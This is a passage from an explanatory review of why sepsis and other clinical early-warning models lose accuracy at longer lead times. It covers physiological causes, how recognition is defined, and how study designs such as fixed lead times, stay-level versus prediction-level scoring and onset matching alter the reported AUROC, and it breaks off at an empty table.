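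Differences between the studies exaggerate the improvement. The 0.47 for v1 came from hospital inpatients, while the newer studies include emergency visits, and 68% of the patients in the study by Dutta and colleagues went home from the emergency department. Most of those patients are easy to tell apart from someone developing sepsis, which raises the AUROC. The best evidence that v2 is better comes from Wong and colleagues, who ran both versions on the same patients and found that v2 did better at every site, both before onset and before recognition.

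### What counts as recognition

No record shows when a doctor first thinks of sepsis, so researchers use an order or a note as a stand-in. Yang and colleagues compare the possible stand-ins. A written note of suspicion is closest to the thought, but staff write notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear time stamps, though some hospitals order lactate by protocol for whole groups of patients. Treatment clearly shows that a doctor has made a decision, but it comes later, and diagnostic codes can lag by days.

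A model can look better or worse than it is depending on what researchers count as recognition of sepsis. If they count a routine lactate test, they exclude useful warnings that came after the test but before anyone suspected sepsis. If they count only antibiotics, they credit the model with alerts that came after a doctor had sent cultures. In both cases, a nurse may have raised the alarm earlier by telephone, and the data would not show it.

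US quality rules reward hospitals for treating suspected sepsis early, and Kamran and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why orders so often came before patients met the criteria. In a hospital where staff act later, the same model could have more time to warn them.

An alert can also be useful after staff place the first order. A patient who has had a lactate test may not yet have received antibiotics, and a high score might persuade a doctor to start them. Evaluations that stop at the first order measure whether the software finds patients before staff do, but they can't show whether it speeds up care for patients whom staff already suspect are ill.

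Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test that dates the start of illness by independent review rather than from clinicians' orders. Reviewers would go through a sample of records hour by hour, seeing only what was available at each point and not the model's scores, and mark when the patient's condition had visibly departed from the expected course. The sample would include patients who recovered without treatment. An alert after the time the reviewers marked, but before the first order or note of suspicion, would be good evidence that the software can find patients whom staff have not yet recognised.

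## Why the warning signal weakens further from onset

An early alert depends on the illness having already changed something in the patient's record. There are usually plenty of changes to find close to onset, but there may be very few a day earlier. Accuracy falls with lead time even when a model predicts a single vital sign. Ferreira and Elvas (2026), in *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients*, trained a model on patients at a Lisbon hospital. Its AUROC was 0.84 for predictions 15 minutes ahead and 0.74 for predictions two hours ahead, presumably because a patient's heart rate in 15 minutes is usually close to what it is now. In sepsis, kidney injury and lung injury, accuracy tends to fall over lead times of hours or days, for several reasons.

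### Compensation and the speed of decline

The body compensates for early illness. A patient who loses fluid from the bloodstream can keep a normal blood pressure for hours because the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow. When these adjustments are no longer enough, blood pressure drops quickly.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral clustering of risk score trajectories stratifies sepsis patients by clinical outcome*, looked for this moment in about 9,000 patients with sepsis. They scored each patient's risk of septic shock, the severe stage in which the circulation fails, and aligned the records at the time the score crossed its alert threshold. Until an hour before the crossing, patients who later did badly had much the same scores as those who later did well. The average score then jumped within 30 to 60 minutes, while lactate and heart rate rose and blood pressure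 fell. The researchers suggest that the jump marks the collapse of a biological control that had been holding the sepsis in check, though they have not identified that control.

The method may explain part of the suddenness. If researchers line patients up at the first threshold crossing, scores just before it are bound to be lower than those just after. Lactate also had the largest weight in the score, and hospitals test it infrequently, so one new result could make the score jump even if the patient had changed slowly.

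Signs of some illnesses appear much earlier. In *Predictive Risk Factors at Admission and a “Burning Point” During Hospitalization*, many blood test results from 296 patients with COVID-19 began to worsen five days before the patients became critically ill. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) cites a 1990 study in which 84% of patients who had a cardiac arrest had visibly deteriorated in the previous eight hours. Both findings come from looking back at patients who did badly, so they don't show how many other patients had the same changes and recovered.

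Patients also worsen at different speeds. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the median time from alert to septic shock was 9.8 hours in the highest-risk group and 29.9 hours in the lowest-risk group. A model that predicts shock a day ahead can find signs mainly in patients who worsen slowly.

This mixture alone can lower the AUROC a lot, because the AUROC is an average over fast and slow patients. Suppose that signs begin 30 hours before onset in a quarter of cases and 6 hours before onset in the rest. Suppose also that the model ranks a case with signs above 95% of non-cases, and a case without signs above only 50%. Four hours before onset, every case has signs and the AUROC is 0.95. Twelve hours before onset, three-quarters of the cases don't have signs yet, so the AUROC is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.61, even though the model ranks cases with signs as well as before.

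### Events and treatments still to come

Long before onset, the event that will cause the illness may not have happened yet. A patient may come in for hip surgery, get a catheter in a large vein on the second day and develop a bloodstream infection from it on the sixth. The record from the first day has no sign of that infection. Similarly, kidney injury can follow a drug that a doctor has not yet prescribed, and lung injury can follow aspiration, in which stomach contents enter the lungs, that has not yet happened.

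Blood transfusion is another example. In *Red blood cell transfusions and the risk of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, intensive-care patients who received red cells had 2.8 times the odds of developing ARDS, after adjustment for age, severity of illness and several other factors. Sicker patients receive more blood, so the transfusions may not have caused all of the difference. Either way, a model that runs before the doctor orders the blood can't use this information.

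Gene activity in the blood is also less predictive further from onset. In *A transcriptomic approach to understand patient susceptibility to pneumonia after abdominal surgery*, researchers calculated a score from genes linked to the immune response. Two days after surgery, the score separated patients who later developed pneumonia from those who did not, with an AUROC of 0.69. The two groups' scores did not differ before surgery or at earlier points after it.

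Treatment between the prediction and the expected onset also changes the outcome. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 50.7% of patients in the lowest-risk group were already on drugs to raise blood pressure when the score crossed the threshold, compared with 14.3% in the highest-risk group. Septic shock later developed in 10.4% of the lowest-risk group and 76.5% of the highest-risk group. The groups also differed in how ill they were, so the figures can't show how much shock the drugs prevented. If treatment prevents the illness, a study counts a correct warning as a false alert, and a longer lead time gives staff more time to treat the patient.

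### Missing tests and common signs

Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so records contain the least data when it would be most useful for an early warning. In the intensive-care records from the PhysioNet challenge, 98% of the hourly lactate values are missing. Software usually fills such gaps with the last known result or an average, and either method can hide a change.

The early signs that do appear are common in patients without the illness. For example, the older definition of sepsis uses four signs of inflammation, and a patient with at least two of them has systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* cites two studies of ward patients, in which nearly 50% and up to 64% had SIRS. Comstedt, Storgaard and Lassen (2009), in *The Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS)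 in acutely hospitalised medical patients*, found SIRS in 154 of 437 emergency admissions in Denmark, but only 66 of the 154 had an infection.

The signs are even less specific in intensive care. In *Defining sepsis in the ICU*, 66% of 1,216 Dutch patients met a strict version that required at least three signs at once, and 38% of those patients had an infection. *Body temperature patterns as a predictor of hospital-acquired sepsis* adds that existing illness can mask a fever or seem to explain it, and that some critical illnesses weaken the body's response to a new infection.

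A blood test of gene activity has a similar problem. According to *Leveraging transcriptomics for precision diagnosis*, critical illness alters the activity of about 80% of the genes active in blood, and the changes overlap heavily between patients with and without an infection.

### What a lower AUROC costs in false alerts

A simple model shows what the fall in AUROC means on a ward. Suppose that the scores of non-cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of cases follow the same curve shifted upwards by d. The difference between a random case's score and a random non-case's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

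AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold of 1.645 gives a specificity of 95%, and the sensitivity at that threshold is Φ(d − 1.645). The table applies this to 1,000 patients, of whom 30 develop the condition.

| AUROC | d | Sensitivity | Cases caught, on average | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 17.0 | 26% | 2.9 |
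| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 9.7 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 18% | 5.5 | 10% | 8.8 |

Every row has the same average number of false alerts, 48.5, which is 5% of the 970 non-cases. The ratio gets worse because the model catches fewer cases. When the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the hospital misses seven more of its 30 cases.

A hospital could instead lower the threshold to keep catching 17 cases. False alerts would rise from about 49 at an AUROC of 0.90 to about 149 at 0.80 and 275 at 0.70. At 0.70, staff would check about 16 patients without the condition for each case they caught.

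Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are approximate. In *Lung injury prediction score for the emergency department*, a score with an AUROC of 0.78 had a specificity of 74% and a sensitivity of 72%, while the formula predicts 67% sensitivity. For the kidney injury model from Hourani and colleagues, the formula predicts 58% sensitivity, but the model reached 73%. The formula underestimated sensitivity for both models, so it is better for comparing AUROCs than for forecasting a particular hospital's alerts.

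### Standing risk and imminent signal

The AUROC rarely falls to 0.5, even days before onset, because a score usually combines standing risk with an imminent signal. Standing risk comes from factors that barely change during a stay, such as age, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or recent major surgery. The imminent signal comes from changes that the developing illness causes, such as a rising pulse or falling urine output.

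*Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* illustrates the difference with heart attacks. A history of heart disease helps predict whether a patient will die from one, but a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is a much stronger predictor.

The signal from a patient's standing risk barely weakens with lead time. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a model using cancer patients' routine blood tests had an AUROC of 0.682 for complications within 10 days and 0.644 for complications within 730 days. For kidney disease, the AUROC at 730 days was still 0.741. The longer windows also include the early cases, which slows the fall somewhat, but a score that stays nearly as accurate over two years is mostly identifying vulnerable people.

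The emergency-department score for lung injury works similarly, using risk factors and conditions already present in the emergency department. Its AUROC of 0.78 would be respectable for an early-warning system. The score helps doctors choose which patients to protect, but without new measurements it can't show when lung injury is about to start.

The bell curves show how standing risk can prop up a long-range AUROC. If the two kinds of information are independent and a model combines them as well as possible, then

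d² = d²(standing) + d²(imminent).

Suppose standing risk alone has an AUROC of 0.70 at any lead time, while the imminent signal alone has an AUROC of 0.85 two hours before onset and 0.55 two days before. Together they have an AUROC of 0.88 at two hours and 0.71 at two days. The two-day figure looks fair, but nearly all of it comes from standing risk. An 80-year-old with diabetes and weak kidneys would have almost the same score on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, whichever day the illness began.

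Time spent in intensive care can by itself produce a fair AUROC. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested models that predict sepsis within 12 hours on PhysioNet records from patients not seen in training. A model that knew only how many hours the patient had spent in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.728. Adding the number of recent measurements of each type, without their results, raised it to 0.761. Adding the results raised it only to 0.779.

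The test probably understates how useful the results are, because the model received only those from the current hour, when most laboratory values are blank. It still shows that an AUROC in the 0.70s can come mostly from how far into the stay a patient is and how closely staff are monitoring them.

Updated measurements can improve predictions considerably. In *72-hour SOFA changes and risk stratification for invasive mechanical ventilation*, a model using pneumonia patients' scores on admission had an AUROC of 0.741 for predicting who would need a ventilator. Adding whether the SOFA score had worsened over 72 hours raised the AUROC to 0.850. SOFA gives extra points for breathing support, so if some patients went on a ventilator during those 72 hours, part of the gain came from the score already reflecting the outcome.

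### How much a longer history helps

*The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* tested how the signal changes with time before onset and with the amount of past data. The researchers used the PhysioNet records of 40,336 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,932 developed sepsis. They trained seven types of model to predict sepsis 0 to 26 hours ahead, using the previous one, two, four or six hours of data. A bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence both forwards and backwards, performed best.

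The network's AUROC fell as the prediction horizon grew, regardless of how much patient history it used. The researchers also compared the average risk it assigned to patients with and without sepsis in a random sample of 100.

| History | Horizon | Average risk, sepsis | Average risk, no sepsis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 hours | 0.85 | 0.035 | 0.82 |
| 6 hours | 0 hours | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
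| 1 hour | 26 hours | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 6 hours | 26 hours | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Six hours of history separated the groups better than one hour did at onset, but much worse 26 hours before it. Longer histories began to reduce sensitivity for predictions about 10 hours ahead, and AUROC for predictions about 15 hours ahead. The researchers conclude that clinicians who want long-range predictions should rely on a few recent measurements.

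That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Six hours of records include everything in the last hour, so they can't hold less information. If the network did worse with them, it probably learned chance patterns from the older data, and a better-trained model might not do worse. The sample was also small, since a random 100 patients would include about seven with sepsis. Training on artificially equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis also inflates the risks the network gives, so the differences in the table are more informative than the risks themselves.

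The evidence is stronger that the gap between the groups narrows with distance from onset, because AUROC in the full test set also fell at longer horizons. The horizon is a look-ahead window, so the 26-hour result also includes patients close to onset. The gap would probably have been even smaller at a fixed lead time of 26 hours.

### Whether better models can remove the decline

Changing the type of model has made little difference so far. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compared several neural networks on predicting sepsis up to six hours ahead, and the best only modestly outperformed other advanced designs. *ICare-DT* (2026) combined a decision-tree model with a neural network that learns its own summary of the record, which raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.832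 to 0.836.

Better training can help more, but mostly close to the event. With a 12-hour window, ordinary training labels a patient as a case 11 hours and 59 minutes before the event but as a non-case two minutes earlier, although the patient looks much the same. *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Pace and colleagues, 2022) replaced this switch with a target that rises gradually as the event approaches. For circulatory failure, its method missed 152 of 2,045 events, while the best earlier method designed for such predictions missed 303, with thresholds set so that half of the positive predictions were correct.

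The new method did better than ordinary training near the event and well outside the window, but slightly worse around the 12-hour mark. Yèche and colleagues argue that the signal around that mark is too noisy for any model to recover the true labels. Their experiment can't prove this for every possible model, since it used one set of measurements and a few kinds of network.

New measurements could reveal some of what compensation and common signs hide. *Leveraging transcriptomics for precision diagnosis* describes studies in which gene patterns predicted infection up to five days before symptoms or diagnosis. In *Urine NGAL as a biomarker for septic AKI*, adding NGAL, a protein that rises in urine when the kidneys are injured, to a model based on clinical data raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.717 to 0.749. For kidney injury severe enough to need dialysis or similar treatment, the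 AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.824.

Taking the usual measurements more often has helped less. In *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, continuous ECG monitoring alone predicted transfer to intensive care or unexpected death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.65, similar to laboratory results or vital signs alone.

Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, trained models on raw signals from bedside monitors. Using 60 minutes of signal instead of 10 raised the average AUROC across eight intensive-care tasks only from 0.606 to 0.609. The models did not always do worse with a longer gap before the outcome. For kidney injury, the AUROC was highest at a gap of six hours, and for sepsis it dipped at four hours and then recovered. Changing the gap also changes which patients and outcomes count, so these results don't show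 that the signal grows stronger further from onset.

Future events set a firmer limit on early prediction. Some are scheduled, such as an operation or a course of a drug that can harm the kidneys, and a model could use the order. But aspirations and catheter infections are unplanned. A model can learn that patients with catheters get more infections, but this ongoing risk doesn't show which day an infection will start.

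## How study design changes the measured effect of lead time

Two research teams can test the same model on the same patients and report different drops in accuracy as lead time increases, because they may differ in which of each patient's scores they count and how they treat patients who never develop the condition. These choices can change the AUROC more than several extra hours of lead time would.

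### Three ways to score the same model

Suppose a model updates its risk score every hour in intensive care. Patient A develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Patient B never develops it and goes home after 80 hours. Researchers want to know how well the model predicts sepsis six hours ahead.

If patient A develops sepsis at hour 30, researchers using a fixed lead time of six hours use only A's score from hour 24. With stay-level evaluation, they use A's highest score from any time before onset. With prediction-level evaluation, they use all of A's hourly scores. The scores from hours 24 to 29 should be high, because sepsis follows within six hours, and the earlier ones should be low.

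Patient B has no onset to count back from, so researchers need a rule for where to end B's record. Some use the end of the stay. Others use onset matching, which gives B an artificial onset at the same point in the stay as a real case's onset. The table shows which of B's scores each rule selects.

| Method | Patient A | Patient B, record ends at discharge | Patient B, matched to A |
|---|---|---|---|
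| Fixed lead time of 6 hours | Score at hour 24 | Score at hour 74 | Score at hour 24 |
| Stay-level | Highest score in hours 1–29 | Highest score in hours 1–80 | Highest score in hours 1–29 |
| Prediction-level | Hours 24–29 should be high, hours 1–23 low | Hours 1–80 should be low | Hours 1–29 should be low |

With a fixed lead time, ending patient B's record at discharge makes the model look better, because at hour 74 B is nearly well enough to leave, and almost any model can tell such a patient from one who is six hours from sepsis.

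With stay-level evaluation, the same rule can make the model look worse, because a longer record gives more chances for one high score. If each hourly score of a patient without sepsis had an independent 2% chance of crossing the alert threshold, 18% of such patients would cross it at least once in 10 hours, and 87% would in 100 hours. A real patient's scores tend to be similar from hour to hour, so the true effect is smaller.

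Some researchers raise an alert the first time the score crosses a threshold and ignore later crossings. *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) used this method on 156,309 intensive-care stays. This is a form of stay-level evaluation, because whether a stay triggers an alert depends only on its highest score.

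Lauritsen and colleagues listed 19 earlier models for predicting sepsis or septic shock, nine of which used some form of fixed lead time. To assign an onset time to patients without sepsis, some teams picked a random time during the stay, one used the last recorded time, and one matched these patients to patients with sepsis. Because the methods differ, the results are not comparable, even at the same number of hours before onset.

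### One model under every method

Do and colleagues tested all three methods, with and without onset matching, on one type of model, a temporal convolutional network, which is a neural network that reads a series of measurements in time order. Every hour, it estimated the risk of sepsis within the next six hours from 48 repeated measurements and four fixed facts such as age. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

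They then tested the network on MIMIC-IV patients not used in training and, without retraining, on the 40,132 stays at Berlin's Charité hospital, 4,134 of which involved sepsis. They excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission and cut every stay off at seven days. The table shows results with a six-hour horizon for the fixed and prediction-level methods, and over the whole stay for the stay-level method.

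| Method | MIMIC-IV, no matching | Change with matching | Berlin, no matching | Change with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lead time | Slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.61 | Minimal |
| Stay-level | Below 0.84 | +0.04 | About 0.67 | +0.08 |
| Prediction-level | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | Minimal |

On MIMIC-IV, the matching rule changed the result more than five hours of lead time did. Matching alone lowered the six-hour result by 0.14. The best result for a fixed lead time, 0.92 at one hour before onset, was less than 0.08 above the unmatched six-hour result.

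At the fixed lead time of six hours, matching seems to have made little difference in Berlin, but leaving it out raised the Berlin results at most other lead times too. Do and colleagues attribute the increase to the last hours before discharge, when patients without sepsis are usually stable. The scores of unmatched patients fell markedly as discharge approached, while those of matched patients stayed closer to the scores of patients who developed sepsis.

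The Berlin results also show that a model can lose more accuracy when it moves to a new hospital than when it predicts further ahead. At the same six-hour horizon, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.17 lower in Berlin than in Boston. On MIMIC-IV, it fell by only 0.03 when the horizon grew from one hour to six. Part of the drop in Berlin may come from the labels, because the Berlin data had no culture results and the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

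Accuracy generally improved as the horizon shortened, whichever method the researchers used. As a check, they also tested horizons of up to 100 hours, reasoning that a model that detects sepsis itself should not do well four days ahead. At long horizons, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 on the Berlin data but stayed high on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. They suggest that the network may have learned general signs of poor health, or habits specific to that hospital, instead of signs of sepsis.

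That explanation is plausible because the network also received a marker for each missing measurement, and hospitals differ in which tests staff skip. But the network could also have stayed accurate at 100 hours by identifying patients with a high baseline risk.

The systematic review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that 52% of the studies that tested a score on new patients counted any event during the hospital stay or within 30 days. According to the review, scores built this way identify generally unwell patients rather than give early warning, and the prediction horizon should be a few days at most.

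Do and colleagues prefer prediction-level evaluation without matching because hospitals monitor patients until they leave. That is a good reason for estimating how a model will perform on a ward. Matching is better for measuring the effect of lead time, because without it the comparison group's time to discharge also affects the result.

### Fewer patients at longer lead times

Researchers can test a 24-hour lead time only in patients who had been in hospital for at least 24 hours before onset. Longer lead times therefore exclude more patients with short stays, and the remaining patients are often sicker or have a different form of the illness.

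*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its model predicts death in intensive care, not sepsis, but the problem is the same. The researchers gave the model 48 hours of data and scored it at six lead times, counting back from death for patients who died and from discharge for survivors. The table gives their results for MIMIC-IV, with the share of patients who died calculated from their counts.

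| Hours before death or discharge | AUROC | Stays tested | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 6,232 | 430 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 0.938 | 5,511 | 407 | 7.4% |
| 12 | 0.907 | 5,085 | 387 | 7.6% |
| 24 | 0.883 | 4,129 | 351 | 8.5% |
| 48 | 0.842 | 2,872 | 276 | 9.6% |
| 72 | 0.789 | 2,183 | 225 | 10.3% |

By 72 hours, 66% of the survivors had dropped out of the test, but only 48% of the patients who died had. The remaining survivors had spent longer in intensive care than those who dropped out, so they were probably sicker and harder to tell apart from patients who would die. The AUROC would therefore probably have fallen somewhat even if the model had been equally good at every lead time for each patient.

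Counting back from discharge, as Pardo and colleagues did, also exaggerates how much AUROC falls as lead time increases. They found that patients who eventually died had high average scores from the earliest data available, and that these scores stayed roughly flat for one to two weeks. Most of the improvement in AUROC close to the outcome came from survivors, whose scores dropped as they recovered. The AUROC at zero hours therefore compares dying patients with people about to leave intensive care, which is the easiest comparison.

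The researchers had also trained the model only on the last 48 hours of each stay, so they regard the results at longer lead times as a lower limit on what a model designed for early warning could achieve. In three other databases, from Amsterdam, Bern and hospitals across the United States, the AUROC also fell steadily, to between 0.729 and 0.772 at 72 hours.

Longer lead times can exclude more patients from studies of sepsis because it often begins soon after admission. In the Boston hospitals studied by Tuttle and colleagues, 759 of 1,049 sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a test 12 hours before onset could include at most 28% of the cases. More of the remaining patients caught their infection in hospital. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that sepsis that starts in hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with.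 A study that compares predictions made one hour and 12 hours before onset may therefore be comparing two kinds of sepsis.

Excluding some patients from the test can even reverse the effect of matching. Do and colleagues found that matching raised the stay-level AUROC when they used whole stays, but lowered it when they took the highest score within a set number of hours before onset and left out patients with shorter stays. They attribute the reversal to these exclusions, which changed the lengths of stay in each group.

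### One score per stay or every score

Tuttle and colleagues measured how much the results for the second version of the Epic model depend on the evaluation method. They ran two analyses on the same model scores from 31,951 hospital stays.

The stay-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, it used the patient's highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62.

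They argue that the stay-level figure is too high because it selects scores using information that nobody has at the time. For a patient with sepsis, it counts only the hours leading up to onset, which is known only afterward, so it leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, so most had little time to produce a false alert.

Do and colleagues found the opposite bias, in which long stays gave patients without sepsis too many chances to have a high score. Both biases arise because stay-level evaluation favours the model when non-cases have few scores and works against it when they have many. The model's AUROC therefore depends partly on how long people stay in hospital.

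### Why other studies of the second Epic model found higher figures

Two other teams that evaluated every prediction from the same model got much better results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.75 to 0.85 within 12 hours, depending on the health system.

Local training probably explains part of the difference, because only Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without it. But it doesn't easily explain why the stay-level and prediction-level results differed so much in Boston, where the stay-level AUROC of 0.86 was within the range of the locally trained models. Scoring individual predictions with a 12-hour window, instead of whole stays, lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 at the sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, compared with 0.24 in the study by Tuttle and colleagues,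 which used an eight-hour window.

The way the average was calculated is a more likely explanation. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. For each AUROC, they compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Pooling all predictions into one AUROC also compares patients at different times, such as one in the third hour with one on the fifth day.

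Pooling predictions across hours raises the AUROC if both sepsis and high scores are more common early in the stay, as they were in Boston. There, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. The increase in AUROC can be large even if the model discriminates poorly at every hour.

For example, suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.62 among early predictions and the same among late ones, and early scores average one standard deviation higher than late ones, whether or not sepsis follows. Suppose also that 80% of the predictions followed by sepsis are early, compared with 20% of those not followed by sepsis, and that scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculations. The pooled AUROC combines four kinds of comparison.

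| Prediction followed by sepsis | Prediction not followed by sepsis | Share of comparisons | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 16% | 0.62 |
| Early | Late | 64% | 0.84 |
| Late | Early | 4% | 0.34 |
| Late | Late | 16% | 0.62 |

The weighted average is 0.75, the same as the lowest site result from Wong and colleagues. Most of the gain comes from comparing early predictions with late ones, and time since admission alone could account for much of that difference. In the test by Hendel described earlier, a model given only the number of hours since admission to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.728.

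Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues state in their main text whether they pooled the hours, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The studies also defined sepsis differently. Tuttle and colleagues used a short bedside version of the organ score, and Wong and colleagues used the full one.

The mix of patients also affects measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that runs the model only in intensive care should expect an AUROC closer to 0.76 than to the overall 0.84.

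The pooled AUROC is closer to a nurse's decision about which patient to see first, because the nurse has to choose among people who arrived at different times. The hourly average is better for measuring how much the model adds to a prediction based on length of stay alone. However, it gives a lot of weight to later hours, when many patients without sepsis are still in hospital but few sepsis cases remain to test the model on.

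Prediction-level studies also differ in how much one long stay counts. At the University of Michigan, the median visit in the study by Wong and colleagues had 93 predictions, and a quarter of visits had 299 or more. At MetroHealth, the median was 11. If every prediction counts equally, a few long stays can dominate the result. Do and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting the predictions to account for length of stay.

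Repeated scores from the same patient also make results look more certain than they are. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission*, a paper on a score for patients who have left intensive care, notes that the usual calculation treats these scores as independent. A hundred scores from one patient contain much less information than one score from each of a hundred patients.

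### Models trained on the wrong moments

Study design can also damage the model itself if researchers train it only on data from a set time before the illness. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this problem temporal bias (*Temporal bias in case-control design*, 2021). It arises when a study compares people at a fixed time before an event with people who never had it, a selection that doctors can't make in advance.

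One study demonstrated the problem by predicting childbirth, because the timing of its early signs is well known. It used 2015 US insurance claims from 30,000 women who gave birth and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not. Some models were trained on one month of records from three months before delivery, when the women were already pregnant. Others were trained on everyone's January records, regardless of when in the year the birth occurred.

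The first group of models did very well when the researchers tested them on records from the same point before delivery, but their performance fell sharply on the January records. Most of the errors were missed births. Many women who gave birth between October and December were not yet pregnant in January, and the models classed them, with high confidence, as not going to give birth. Models trained on January records did better than the first group did on those records, but worse than the first group had done in its original test.

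A neural network beat a simple regression when the test used the same distance from delivery, but did worse on the January records. Yuan and colleagues conclude that better algorithms can't make up for data collected at the wrong times.

Childbirth is an extreme case because the signs appear suddenly, and a woman in January may not be pregnant yet. Sepsis usually develops over hours, and most patients who develop it in hospital are already ill. The error is therefore likely to be smaller, but it goes in the same direction, because a model trained only on the hours just before sepsis has no data on the same patients from a day earlier.

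Lauritsen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared five algorithms on their Danish hospital data. The two AUROCs given earlier, 0.906 for a fixed lead time and 0.756 for a sliding window of repeated predictions, came from different algorithms. Extra trees, a method that averages many randomised decision trees, was the best with the fixed lead time but the worst with the sliding window, where its AUROC was 0.566. The best algorithm for the sliding window was second worst with the fixed lead time, at 0.777.

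The result shows that a developer who chooses an algorithm by its fixed-lead-time performance may choose the worst one for continuous monitoring. It does not show a single trained model failing on a ward, because each algorithm was trained separately for each design. The proportion of cases also differed, with one case for every 15 non-cases in the fixed-lead-time design and one for every 750 in the sliding-window design.

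Yuan and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the time before the event at random, so that the training data cover every stage of the illness. Alternatively, they suggest dividing each patient's record into days or weeks and using all of them, or starting every patient from a point that staff would recognise at the time, such as admission. All three methods need records that begin before the illness does.

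### A design that isolates lead time

To measure the effect of lead time alone, researchers would need to vary only the number of hours before onset. They could start by choosing the longest lead time they want to test, such as 24 hours, and including only patients whose sepsis began at least that long after the first usable score. They would then test the same patients at every lead time.

Next, they would match each case to patients who were still in the same type of unit, and still free of sepsis, at the hour the case's sepsis began. *Survival prediction models* describes a version of the AUROC with a similar rule, in which the comparison group is everyone who has not had the event by a given time. The matched patients can include people who develop sepsis later, so the researchers don't need to know how each stay ended.

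They would then run one model on all of these patients 24, 12, 6 and 1 hours before the case's onset. For example, if a patient developed sepsis at hour 40, they would compare that patient's scores with those of the matched patients at hours 16, 28, 34 and 39. Length of stay and closeness to discharge would affect the two groups similarly, and no patient would drop out as the lead time grew. They would report the AUROC and the sensitivity at a fixed false-alert rate for each lead time.

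None of the studies described here used this full design. Do and colleagues used one model, matched times and many lead times, but the patients changed with the lead time. Pardo and colleagues also used one model at several lead times, but both the patients and their time to discharge changed.

The design would leave out sepsis that begins soon after arrival, which made up most sepsis cases in the Boston hospitals. Researchers could repeat the analysis with a maximum lead time of six hours to include more of these patients, as long as they did not combine the two sets of results into one curve. A hospital would still need a prediction-level test on all its patients, because matching removes the easy cases that staff see every day.

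Testing one model at several lead times shows how its accuracy falls as it predicts further ahead of onset. Because a model trained to predict six hours ahead may miss signs that matter at 24 hours, researchers who want to know how early a signal exists would need to train a separate model for each lead time and test them all on the same matched patients.

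## Sepsis: accuracy from hours to a day ahead

Together, the sepsis studies below show roughly how much accuracy models lose as lead time grows by hours or days, though none isolates lead time as cleanly as the design just described.

Burdick, Pino and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction*, measured accuracy over the longest range, at six fixed lead times from 0 to 48 hours. *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* covers only two to six hours, in intensive care. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reports that an older Danish model from Lauritsen's team had an AUROC of 0.856 three hours before onset, and Burdick and colleagues give its AUROC at 24 hours as 0.76. The table also includes the international intensive-care study by Moor and colleagues, a 2021 test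 of the first Epic model (v1) at the University of Michigan, and Wong and colleagues' test of the second (v2).

| Study | Patients | What the hours mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
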